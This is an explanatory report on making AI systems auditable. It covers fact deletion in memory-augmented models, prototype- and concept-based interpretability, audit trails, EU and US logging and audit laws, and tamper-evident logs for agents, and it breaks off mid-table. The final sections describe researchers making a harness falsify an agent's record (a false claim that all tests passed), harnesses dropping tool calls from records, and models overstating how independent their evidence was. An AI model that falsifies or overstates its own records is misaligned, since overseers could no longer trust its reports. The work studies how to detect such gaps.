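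In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a model forgets a fact when its record is deleted. They asked the model for each fact with the record in place, with the record deleted, and with the record deleted and the search turned off. A correct answer with the search off would suggest that the fact was in the weights.

This happened in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times. The result is strong evidence that the training worked, and it comes from researchers at Berkeley rather than the Cornell team that developed the model. However, an LMLM is trained to continue after successful lookups, so turning the search off puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it might not output everything stored in its weights.

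More of the deleted facts came back when the search was on. The researchers used the database released with the model and built others designed to make deletion difficult.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, search on |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | About 46% | 0.7% |
| One standard record for each fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
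| Extra records with the same subject but another answer | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra records that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

The model often failed even before the deletion, so the last column makes forgetting look more complete than it was. If the facts that survived were among those it originally got right, about 41% of its correct answers survived in the hardest database, compared with 1.5% in the released one.

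In the hardest database, deleting the record of the US capital left other records that still led to Washington, such as one about the seat of government. The bank would have the same problem if it deleted the "early-repayment charge" but kept an "early exit fee" of 2%.

Raeesi and Roed also found that for nearly all the answers that stayed correct after a deletion, the search had returned no equivalent of the deleted record. This partly follows from the definitions, because a complete deletion leaves no equivalent record to find, so the result mainly confirms that the deletions were complete. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator has more control than the model over what the system forgets.

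### Records that lead to a document

A record of the 2% charge is more useful to an auditor if it also identifies the schedule that the charge came from. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides this link. Each entry in its database is an exact piece of text from a source document, so the auditor can trace an answer to its entry and then to the document.

The model searches with its internal values instead of a written query. When it produces a marker that opens a fact, the program takes the model's list of numbers at that point and finds the entry with the most similar list. To teach the model to produce useful lists, the researchers had a language model write a question for each fact. Training then moved the list for a fact's place in the text closer to the list for its question and away from the lists for other questions.

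This lets the database store facts that don't fit the form of an entity, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM stored about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million for a version of the earlier design using the same text. A larger database that included educational web pages had 2.2 billion entries. The disadvantage is that an auditor can still read the search results but can no longer read the model's query. If the assistant retrieves the charge for the wrong mortgage, it will be harder to tell whether the query was for the wrong product or the search failed.

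The largest Co-LMLM, with 360 million parameters, predicted text better than a public model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows how much a good database can add to a small model, but the questions don't test reasoning or conversation.

### Can a finished model learn to look facts up?

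Most banks can't train a model from scratch. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) instead fine-tunes existing Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to query a database while writing. It too leaves the returned values out of the loss, but the models had already learned many facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning didn't remove them.

KARLA therefore makes the source visible only when the model uses the database. The program marks each value it inserts, and if a lookup fails, it adds a failure marker before the model continues from memory. On test passages written from the database, lookups supplied 22% of the tokens in the general-knowledge passages and 13% in the medical ones. The bank could use the failure markers to block any figure that follows a failed lookup.

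KARLA would also have to handle multiple matching values differently. The program picks one at random, which is acceptable when a biography can mention any of a singer's awards, but not when a mortgage charge depends on the year.

### Building a prediction from prototypes

PRISM exposes groups of similar training examples instead of individual facts. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, created it with researchers at Harvard. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only the last step of the network.

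In an ordinary network, the last layer produces a list of numbers z, called the hidden state. Multiplying it by a table of weights W gives a score for every token. PRISM first compares z with a bank of prototypes, which are learned lists of the same length. It selects the most similar ones and writes z as a weighted sum of them plus a remainder r:

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_k p_k + r

Multiplying both sides by W splits every token's score in the same way:

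Wz = a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + … + a_k(Wp_k) + Wr

The weights a are never negative, and most prototypes have a weight of zero. The largest model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which it uses at most 32 for any token.

Take the earlier example in which "2" has a score of 3 and "3" has a score of 1, and suppose that only two prototypes are active. The scores might break down like this:

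| Part of the score | "2" | "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for fees | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Prototype for percentages | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the fee prototype leaves scores of 1.2 and 0.6, so the probability of "2" falls from 88% to 65%. An engineer can calculate this exactly without running the rest of the network again.

Training also pulls each prototype towards the hidden state of a real token, and each token's hidden state towards a prototype. Without this pull, the prototypes still helped to predict text but were hard to interpret. In a children's story about baking a cake, the top prototype favoured words such as "tiger" and "gorilla". With the pull, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "dessert".

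### What prototypes cost

Ley and colleagues trained ordinary and PRISM models on the same 10 billion tokens and compared their average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Parameters and training text | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89% | 48.95% |
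| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM lowered accuracy by at most 2.35 percentage points, but even a small gap in accuracy can take much more training to close. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens of Nemotron text to reach 49.75%, about the score the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

The tie at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu also needs some caution, because it came from a later, stronger PRISM run. In the company's earlier post, *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) reported the same loss for the ordinary model but a worse one for PRISM. Some of PRISM's improvement may come from extra tuning that the ordinary model didn't get.

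The prototypes themselves add little. At the largest size they increased the number of parameters by 1.7% and slowed training by about 3%.

### Building a prediction from concepts

Guide Labs also developed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that breaks its predictions down into concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

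They first built a list of concepts. A language model tagged a sample of the training text, a program grouped the nearly 14 million different tags into clusters, and a language model named the clusters. After merging duplicates, they had 33,732 concepts, mostly topics but also tones and references to groups of people. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

The labels apply to whole passages, but Steerling has to detect concepts token by token. Training therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage. If the model gives "mortgage lending" a probability of 50% at one token and 60% at another, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%.

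Named concepts can't cover everything in a text, so Steerling also learns a much larger set of unnamed ones. The score of each possible token is

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Training encourages the named and unnamed parts to carry different information, and sometimes drops the unnamed part so that the model doesn't rely on it too much.

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a good result, but the models also differed in their training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

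Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module and concluded that it reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. But their fitted curves are very uncertain. For conventional models that predict the next token, the estimated lowest achievable loss was 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, and the 90% interval for the second figure ran from about 0.5 to 1.6. Madsen and colleagues attribute part of the steeper improvement with the module to its large concept library, which put the smallest models at a disadvantage. The curves are therefore weak evidence about the module's effect on performance in models much larger than Steerling.

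### How much bypasses the readable part?

Ley and Adebayo call PRISM's prototypes "causally faithful" because each one contributes an exact part of the score. This is true of the last step, but their equations show that adding the remainder to the prototypes restores the original hidden state. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state into arbitrary lists and a remainder, and the parts would add up just as exactly. The split is therefore informative only if the readable parts account for most of the score and mean something.

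Ley and colleagues tested the first point on a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The full model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 29%. This fell to 15% without the remainder and to below 0.01% without the prototypes. The prediction clearly depends mostly on the prototypes in this last step, but the remainder's contribution is too large to ignore.

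Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's scores, below the 91.5% they had predicted from their smaller models. The 87.6% includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a score, unnamed concepts 7.8 and the remainder 1.2, the concept share would be 88%, but an auditor could attribute only 10% of the score to named concepts.

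The earlier layers leave a bigger gap. In PRISM's largest model, 48 layers produce the hidden state before the model uses the prototypes. An assistant that reads the 2% in the schedule could reach the same hidden state as one that recalls it, and the same prototypes would then be active in both.

Steerling has a separate method that gradually replaces a word in the prompt with the mask token used in training and measures the effect on the answer. Because the model was trained on many masked tokens, the result is easier to trust than one from blanking out words in an ordinary model. But if the weights also contain the charge, masking it in the schedule may barely change the answer, as in other removal tests.

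Parts of an LMLM are also unreadable, including the computations that determine when it looks something up, what it searches for and how it describes the result. Even when it retrieves a correct record of a 2% charge, the model can wrongly add that the charge applies for ten years instead of five. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the same kind of limit for Steerling. They call interpretability a guarantee for specific questions about a model and don't claim that people can understand the whole network.

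### Does a label mean what it says?

Unlike a database record, which has a plain meaning, a prototype has to be interpreted. Claude Sonnet 4 named PRISM's prototypes from the words they favour and the training passages where they are most active. It gave the name "psychological concepts" to prototype 8630, which is active after phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". A better label might be "words that follow 'a sense of'". An auditor who saw only the name could easily think the model was reasoning about psychology. Ley and colleagues intend the labels only as short summaries of surface behaviour.

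Many prototypes have little to do with subject matter. In the 2025 version, about 35% handled parts of words and about 20% handled grammar.

Steerling's concepts were named before training, so the model might use a concept for something its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage. Their example is a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its calculated effect on an answer would be correct, but the label would leave out part of the reason.

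Human annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts and judged whether each list formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of cases, found 27% borderline and said no in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible labels from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The language model's labels averaged 3.98, labels written by people averaged 3.50, and the labels of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

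This shows that the labels usually describe the training text well, but not what Steerling does with the concepts, because the words came from the text rather than the model. To test that, a language model judged whether the tokens each concept favours match its label, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. The match is fairly good, especially since training didn't directly reward it, but many individual labels could still be wrong.

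Suppressing a concept can also reveal effects that its label doesn't describe. When the researchers subtracted one for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They solved this by lowering only the scores of tokens whose scores the concept raised. This makes the control more useful, but the concept still has effects beyond publishing.

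### From a prototype to a training document

PRISM can list the training passages closest to each active prototype, but this doesn't identify the source of an answer. With 10 billion training tokens and 32 active prototypes per token, each prototype is active at about 20 million tokens on average. The closest passages show what kind of text the prototype represents, but not that the model learned the answer from them.

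Ley and colleagues rank individual training examples by influence scores calculated using only the prototypes. Each token uses so few prototypes that they can store the necessary numbers in advance. With these stored numbers, the method was 470 times faster on the 124-million-parameter model than EK-FAC, a variant of K-FAC that covers the whole network. Without them, it was only about twice as fast.

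The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's on five test prompts, but Ley and colleagues don't treat EK-FAC's rankings as the correct answer. The faster method also kept about 80% of the top-ranked examples from their full calculation. This shows that the shortcut loses little, but it doesn't show that the full calculation finds real causes.

Steerling makes a weaker claim about training data. It searches for training passages with a similar meaning, and Madsen and colleagues state that the results show similarity, not influence. In a test of the search index, a training passage appeared among its own ten closest matches 96.8% of the time. This confirms that the index works, but finding the source of an answer to a customer about a 2% charge is much harder, because the answer is not a copy of a training passage.

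Guide Labs has a commercial interest in both PRISM and Steerling, and its own staff took part in all these tests. An outside group could check PRISM's influence scores much as Sindlinger and colleagues checked other methods, by retraining a small model without the examples that PRISM ranks highest. The group could test Steerling by writing new mortgage questions that avoid the usual vocabulary, then checking whether the mortgage concepts still become active and whether suppressing them changes the answers in ways that fit their labels.

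## What must be recorded so that someone can be held accountable?

An organisation has to record which model and settings it used, what it changed and when, and who approved each change. Most of these facts arise after training, in the software and committees around the model, so the network doesn't contain them. An auditor couldn't find out who approved the model's release by inspecting its concepts, even if they were readable, or by questioning it, even if it answered honestly.

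### Why a candid model is not enough

Ojewale and colleagues note that accountability applies to people and organisations, whom an internal review, a regulator or a court can question. If the bank's assistant quotes a wrong charge, the bank can repair it by retraining, but this has no consequences for the manager who released it untested.

To decide who should answer for the error, an investigator needs facts that the model never received. Suppose a customer asks the assistant which version it is, how the bank has configured it, who approved it and what changed last month:

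- The supplier may have named the version after training, so the weights may contain only the names of earlier models.
- The program that draws the tokens applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the setting doesn't appear in the context.
- The bank's committee approved the release when training was already complete.
- If an engineer replaced the bank's instructions last month, the context contains only the new ones.

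The bank could add all these facts to the context for the assistant to repeat, but it would need an accurate record to copy them from, and an auditor would do better to read that record directly. Rewarding the right answers in training wouldn't help for long either, because an assistant that learned to reply "version 3" would give a false answer as soon as the bank installed version 4.

### What to log at each stage

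Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a model's whole lifecycle, from collecting its training data to handling complaints.

| Stage | What the trail should include |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, test results, the decision to release |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, how the organisation gets access to it, intended and excluded uses, the person who owns the project |
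| Adaptation and testing | Version of the fine-tuning data, human feedback, prompts, search indexes, test results and their limits |
| Deployment | Where and when the system went live, its settings, who can change it or withdraw it, which users may have it |
| Operation | When and how much people use it, regular checks, incidents, who dealt with them, the reason for each update |

Prompts and search indexes need version numbers, as models do. The bank could change the assistant's answers by editing one line of its prompt, and a log that covered only the weights would not record the edit.

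Many companies already use software that tracks training runs, including the data, code and scores. It usually doesn't record who approved a change or on what conditions, and those details may exist only in emails. Ojewale and colleagues therefore record human decisions in the same log as the technical information. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed statement of fact, for example that the bank has a licence for its training data. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents.

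### Capture, storage and use

The proposed system has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code inside the existing software log events such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. People enter approvals and waivers through a form. Every log entry carries identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator can connect events from different programs.

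The storage layer only adds entries and never edits them. It links them with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data:

hₙ = SHA-256(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard formula for computing a fingerprint of each log entry, and any change to the entry will almost certainly change its fingerprint. Each fingerprint also depends on the previous one. If someone altered entry 4, it would no longer match its fingerprint, and if they recalculated that fingerprint, the mismatch would appear at entry 5. Whether an outsider can trust the log also depends on who writes and holds it.

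In the use layer, an auditor checks these links, selects the entries for one model or period, compares two releases and exports the evidence. Software can also apply rules to the log, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

If a supplier refuses to show the bank its internal logs, it can instead give the bank a signed reference to a log entry, with the model version and a fingerprint of the model's files. The bank can later confirm that both companies are referring to the same model, without seeing the supplier's training data.

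### A complaint about a mortgage

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such a log with BankGPT, an imaginary assistant similar to the one in this report's example. A bank fine-tunes a supplier's model on old customer-service transcripts and releases it to some of its web and mobile customers. The assistant explains mortgages and estimates what customers can afford, while loan officers make the lending decisions. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters found unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

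The log below is an invented example that uses their types of event. The customer spoke to the assistant on 2 June.

| Date | Event | Details | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Approval | Base model 4.1 and transcript dataset 7 for fine-tuning | Model risk committee |
| 10 February | Fine-tuning ends | Model M3 from dataset 7 | Training program |
| 14 February | Evaluation | 94% correct on 500 product questions, none about suitability | Testing program |
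| 20 February | Risk waiver | Release without a suitability test, until 30 April | Head of digital channels |
| 20 February | Approval | M3 for 5% of web customers | Model risk committee |
| 21 February | Deployment | M3 live for 5% of web customers, prompt 11, temperature 0.2 | Release program |
| 12 May | Rollout change | M3 live for 50% of web customers | Release engineer |
| 19 May | Settings change | Prompt 12 replaces prompt 11 | Product team |
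| 2 June | Reply | M3, fingerprint of the reply | Serving program |
| 9 September | Incident | Complaint about an unsuitable mortgage | Branch loan officer |

An investigator can tell from these entries that the customer's reply came from M3, with prompt 12 and a temperature of 0.2. The investigator can also see two control failures. The committee approved M3 for 5% of web customers, but an engineer extended it to 50% without a recorded approval. M3 also stayed live without a suitability test after the waiver expired on 30 April.

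The bank now knows whom to question. The release engineer may have had permission by email, in which case the failure is in the record-keeping. The head of digital channels has to explain why nobody acted when the waiver ended. If the bank picked customers at random and kept the original 5% in the larger group, there is a 90% chance that this customer got the assistant only because of the expansion. A log of which customers were in the pilot would show whether that happened.

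The log doesn't show why the assistant recommended that mortgage. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. Prompt 12 is an obvious possible cause because it came into use two weeks before the conversation. The bank could test this by running M3 many times with each version of the prompt and comparing the recommendations. It can do this only because it recorded both versions.

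The investigator also can't read the reply, because the log contains only its fingerprint. If the bank kept a transcript elsewhere, or the customer saved an exact copy, the investigator can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it.

### What the prototype leaves untested

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library, which they describe as a proof of concept that covers only part of the design. It can log training runs, datasets and requests to a live model, record approvals and waivers, and check the chain of fingerprints.

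BankGPT is a thought experiment, and no bank used the library to investigate a real complaint. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the extra work is modest because a developer adds only a few lines of code. That seems plausible for the programs they chose, but those programs are weaker evidence about the work required at a large bank with dozens of connected systems. The library also doesn't keep the log confidential, so a user would have to add encryption and access controls.

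They leave two questions to future research: how developers, auditors and regulators would use such records, and whether people behave differently when they know an audit trail exists. The engineer in the example might have asked for approval if the form had required it, or might have found a way around the form.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers more often publish a model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card does the same for a wider system, including its safeguards. These cards help the bank choose a supplier, and a good card might include a warning that the model gives poor financial advice.

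But a card describes a model at one moment, usually its release, and people compile it by hand from internal notes. The same card applies to every company that rents the model, so it can't include the bank's prompt 12 or the bank's decision to extend the assistant to half of its web customers. Updating the card more often would help with changes to the model, but the supplier still wouldn't know what each company had done with the model.

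Developers also choose what to write in their cards. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes a shift from laws that rely on such documents to laws that require independent verification.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places its main logging duties on high-risk systems, which include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, and those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only quotes fees probably isn't high-risk, but BankGPT's affordability estimates could make it so. The Act would apply to a British bank only if the bank had a connection with the EU, such as customers there who use the assistant's output.

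The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify which data other systems must log, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises choosing the data according to the system's purpose and risks. Article 12 doesn't mention approvals or waivers, so a bank could log every request and still be unable to establish who authorised the 50% rollout.

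*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when failures arise from how people and systems share the work. In Ojewale and colleagues' second scenario, for example, an assistant drafts notes for doctors, and some patients then get late follow-up care. Investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any changes, which a log of the assistant's output alone wouldn't show.

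Four other articles in the 2024 text of the Act bear on the same records:

- Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market or into service under its own name, to give users of the system clear instructions. These cover its purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
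- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.
- Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

A bank that puts an assistant into service under its own name could be both provider and deployer. In the BankGPT case, a bank that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted its February approvals in August, before the complaint arrived in September. However, under the Act, financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires, which may mean a longer period.

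The summary of training content has a different purpose, which is to tell copyright holders and researchers what kinds of data a developer used.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. Article 53 belongs to the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

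### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit rules for companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

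The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has named senior staff to carry out its safety rules and given them enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and keeps the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

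These provisions create accountability in the full sense, with named people, someone to question them and possible penalties. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

However, the audit checks only whether a developer complies with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It wouldn't examine a wrong mortgage charge, and a bank that rents a model doesn't have to commission an audit.

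California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates the auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a role at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

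The audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. If a developer withheld its approval records, for example, the report should disclose that gap instead of simply listing no violations. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

AB 1405 doesn't itself require any company to have an audit, and registration isn't a state endorsement. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can check whether AI systems comply with state law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", though the Illinois audits and the Californian register start later.

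### Where trained behaviour could help

Training could make some of these duties easier to fulfil, but none of them can rest on it alone.

| Duty | What a trained model could add | What an organisation still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Warnings about possible mistakes | Build software that records events with or without a warning |
| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Answers that express uncertainty and give sources | Test the system and describe its limits |
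| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Nothing | Store the logs and control who can delete them |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | A first draft | Keep records of the data |
| Independent audit (SB 315) | Help with searching documents | Hire an outsider and open the records |
| Registration of auditors (AB 1405) | Nothing | Register and stay independent |

Trained behaviour is probably most useful here for flagging problems. Training could reward the assistant for confessing when it gives advice outside its approved purpose, and the bank's software could turn each confession into an incident entry. A person would then review a few dozen conversations instead of 10,000. But OpenAI's confessions missed some violations, so the bank would still need the ordinary entries for unflagged conversations.

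### Privacy and cost

People tell a mortgage assistant about their income, their debts and perhaps a divorce or an illness. If someone stole a complete log of these conversations, it could do more harm than a wrong charge. Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend recording as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata to full text, and logging who has read the records.

This protects customers but hinders the investigation, since nobody can judge a reply from its length and time. The bank could keep the transcripts in a separate store with stricter access and a deletion date, and put only their fingerprints in the permanent log. Deleting a transcript would then leave the chain of entries intact. The software should add a secret random number to each short reply before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, an intruder could try likely replies such as "The charge is 2%" until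 one matched.

Employees also have privacy interests, and a log that names the engineer behind every change could be used to monitor them. Ojewale and colleagues warn against this and argue that access to the log should be legitimate, proportionate and itself open to audit. The bank could give investigators the names only when they open an incident.

The objection about cost is stronger for audits than for storage. At 10,000 questions a month, with one entry for each request and one for each reply, the bank would add 240,000 entries a year. At a kilobyte each, they would take up about 240 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Larger services can produce millions of entries, too many for any auditor to read, so they need software that summarises the log and finds unusual events.

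People's time is more expensive. In a letter cited in a 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said that the field was still developing and that audits were costly. The Illinois law partly addresses this concern by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A smaller organisation could sensibly start by logging versions, settings and approvals, which change rarely and take a few minutes to enter. In the BankGPT example, those entries were enough to uncover the expired waiver and the unapproved expansion.

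## Can an outsider trust the record of what an AI agent did?

An outsider can often confirm that nobody has changed a record since a certain time, but usually can't tell from the record alone whether it was true when written. Checking that takes a second account of the same events, kept by someone else. This matters most for agents, because they take many steps that nobody watches. Outside investigators at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used agents' messages and files to reconstruct the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

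Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that can open the fee schedule, look up a customer's mortgage and send letters. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, passes messages to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and usually writes the log. If the harness has a fault or someone has tampered with it, the log comes from the same program an outsider needs to check.

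### What a hash chain proves

The hash chain in Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail calculates each fingerprint as hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁), where H is SHA-256. A toy version of H is enough to show what such a chain can prove. In this version, each entry is a number v, and H is the remainder when v + 7hₙ₋₁ is divided by 97, with h₀ = 0.

Suppose the agent opens schedule 12, finds a charge of 1.5% and wrongly tells the customer 2.0%. With charges written in tenths of a percent, the three entries are 12, 15 and 20. Later, someone at the bank changes the second entry from 15 to 20, so that the agent seems to have copied the schedule correctly.

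| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened schedule 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Schedule gives 1.5% (changed to 2.0%) | 2 | 7 |
| 3. Told the customer 2.0% | 34 | 69 |

If the bank changes only the entry, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 2. If the bank also changes that fingerprint to 7, the third fingerprint is wrong. But if it recalculates the whole chain as 12, 7 and 69, all the fingerprints match again, and only someone who had kept the original third fingerprint, 34, would notice.

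Now suppose the harness wrote a false figure, 2.0%, in the second entry from the start. The fingerprints are 12, 7 and 69 from the first day and never change. Every check passes, because the checks only detect changes made after an entry is written.

A digital signature has the same limit, because a harness can sign a false entry. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. At the signed level, an outsider can confirm who sealed a record without relying on the system that produced it.

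### Publishing the fingerprints

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a way to stop an operator from recalculating the whole chain. Their recorder writes an entry for each action, with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and environment involved
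- the versions of the software
- any other agent that delegated the task

After every 100 entries, the recorder combines their fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, M, remains. To check that an entry belongs to the batch, an auditor needs only about seven other fingerprints instead of the other 99 entries. The recorder then links batch t to the batch before it:

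Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes R on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite. The entries stay private, but the operator can give an auditor the keys to particular ones.

The researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the final entry because no later entry depends on it. The Merkle tree detected all ten. Neither could detect a fork, in which an operator shows two people different versions of a log with the same beginning, because each version is consistent by itself. Comparing the versions with the published fingerprints revealed every fork.

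The full system added about 48 millionths of a second per entry. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one, at the fees the researchers assumed. They consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Publication is worth paying for when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust.

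Bindschaedler and colleagues state two limits that matter more than the cost. The recorder protects the entries it receives, but some may never reach it. An intruder who takes over the computer can also write false entries from then on. They also note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs but not cryptographic protection.

### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether sixteen agent frameworks keep a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. None did. Thirteen kept nothing suitable, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. One of those logs had a checksum over its own entries.

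A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators re-judged other properties but not this one. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it doesn't show what closed products such as Claude Code record.

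To test whether a harness's own hash chain would expose a false record, the researchers added one to aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify its records. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Records also had gaps that nobody had planted. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, exactly as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Overall, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing. SWE-agent accepts one call at a time, so when the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them and prompted the model for a single call. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

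The refused calls never ran, so these records hid only what the model tried to do. The bank would still want to know if its agent tried to send a letter to the wrong customer and the harness happened to refuse. Such gaps were much rarer elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

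Dai and colleagues gave three language models records of programming tasks and asked what had gone wrong in the code. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs with the record, but in 17% or less with only the final code. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a program traced each quotation to whoever wrote it. All three models overstated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed this for 87% of its quotations, but it was true of only 69%. The other two overstated the share by 46 and 55 percentage points.

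The researchers then removed, rewrote or invented one message or tool result in each of 115 records. Models and people read the altered and original versions separately.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
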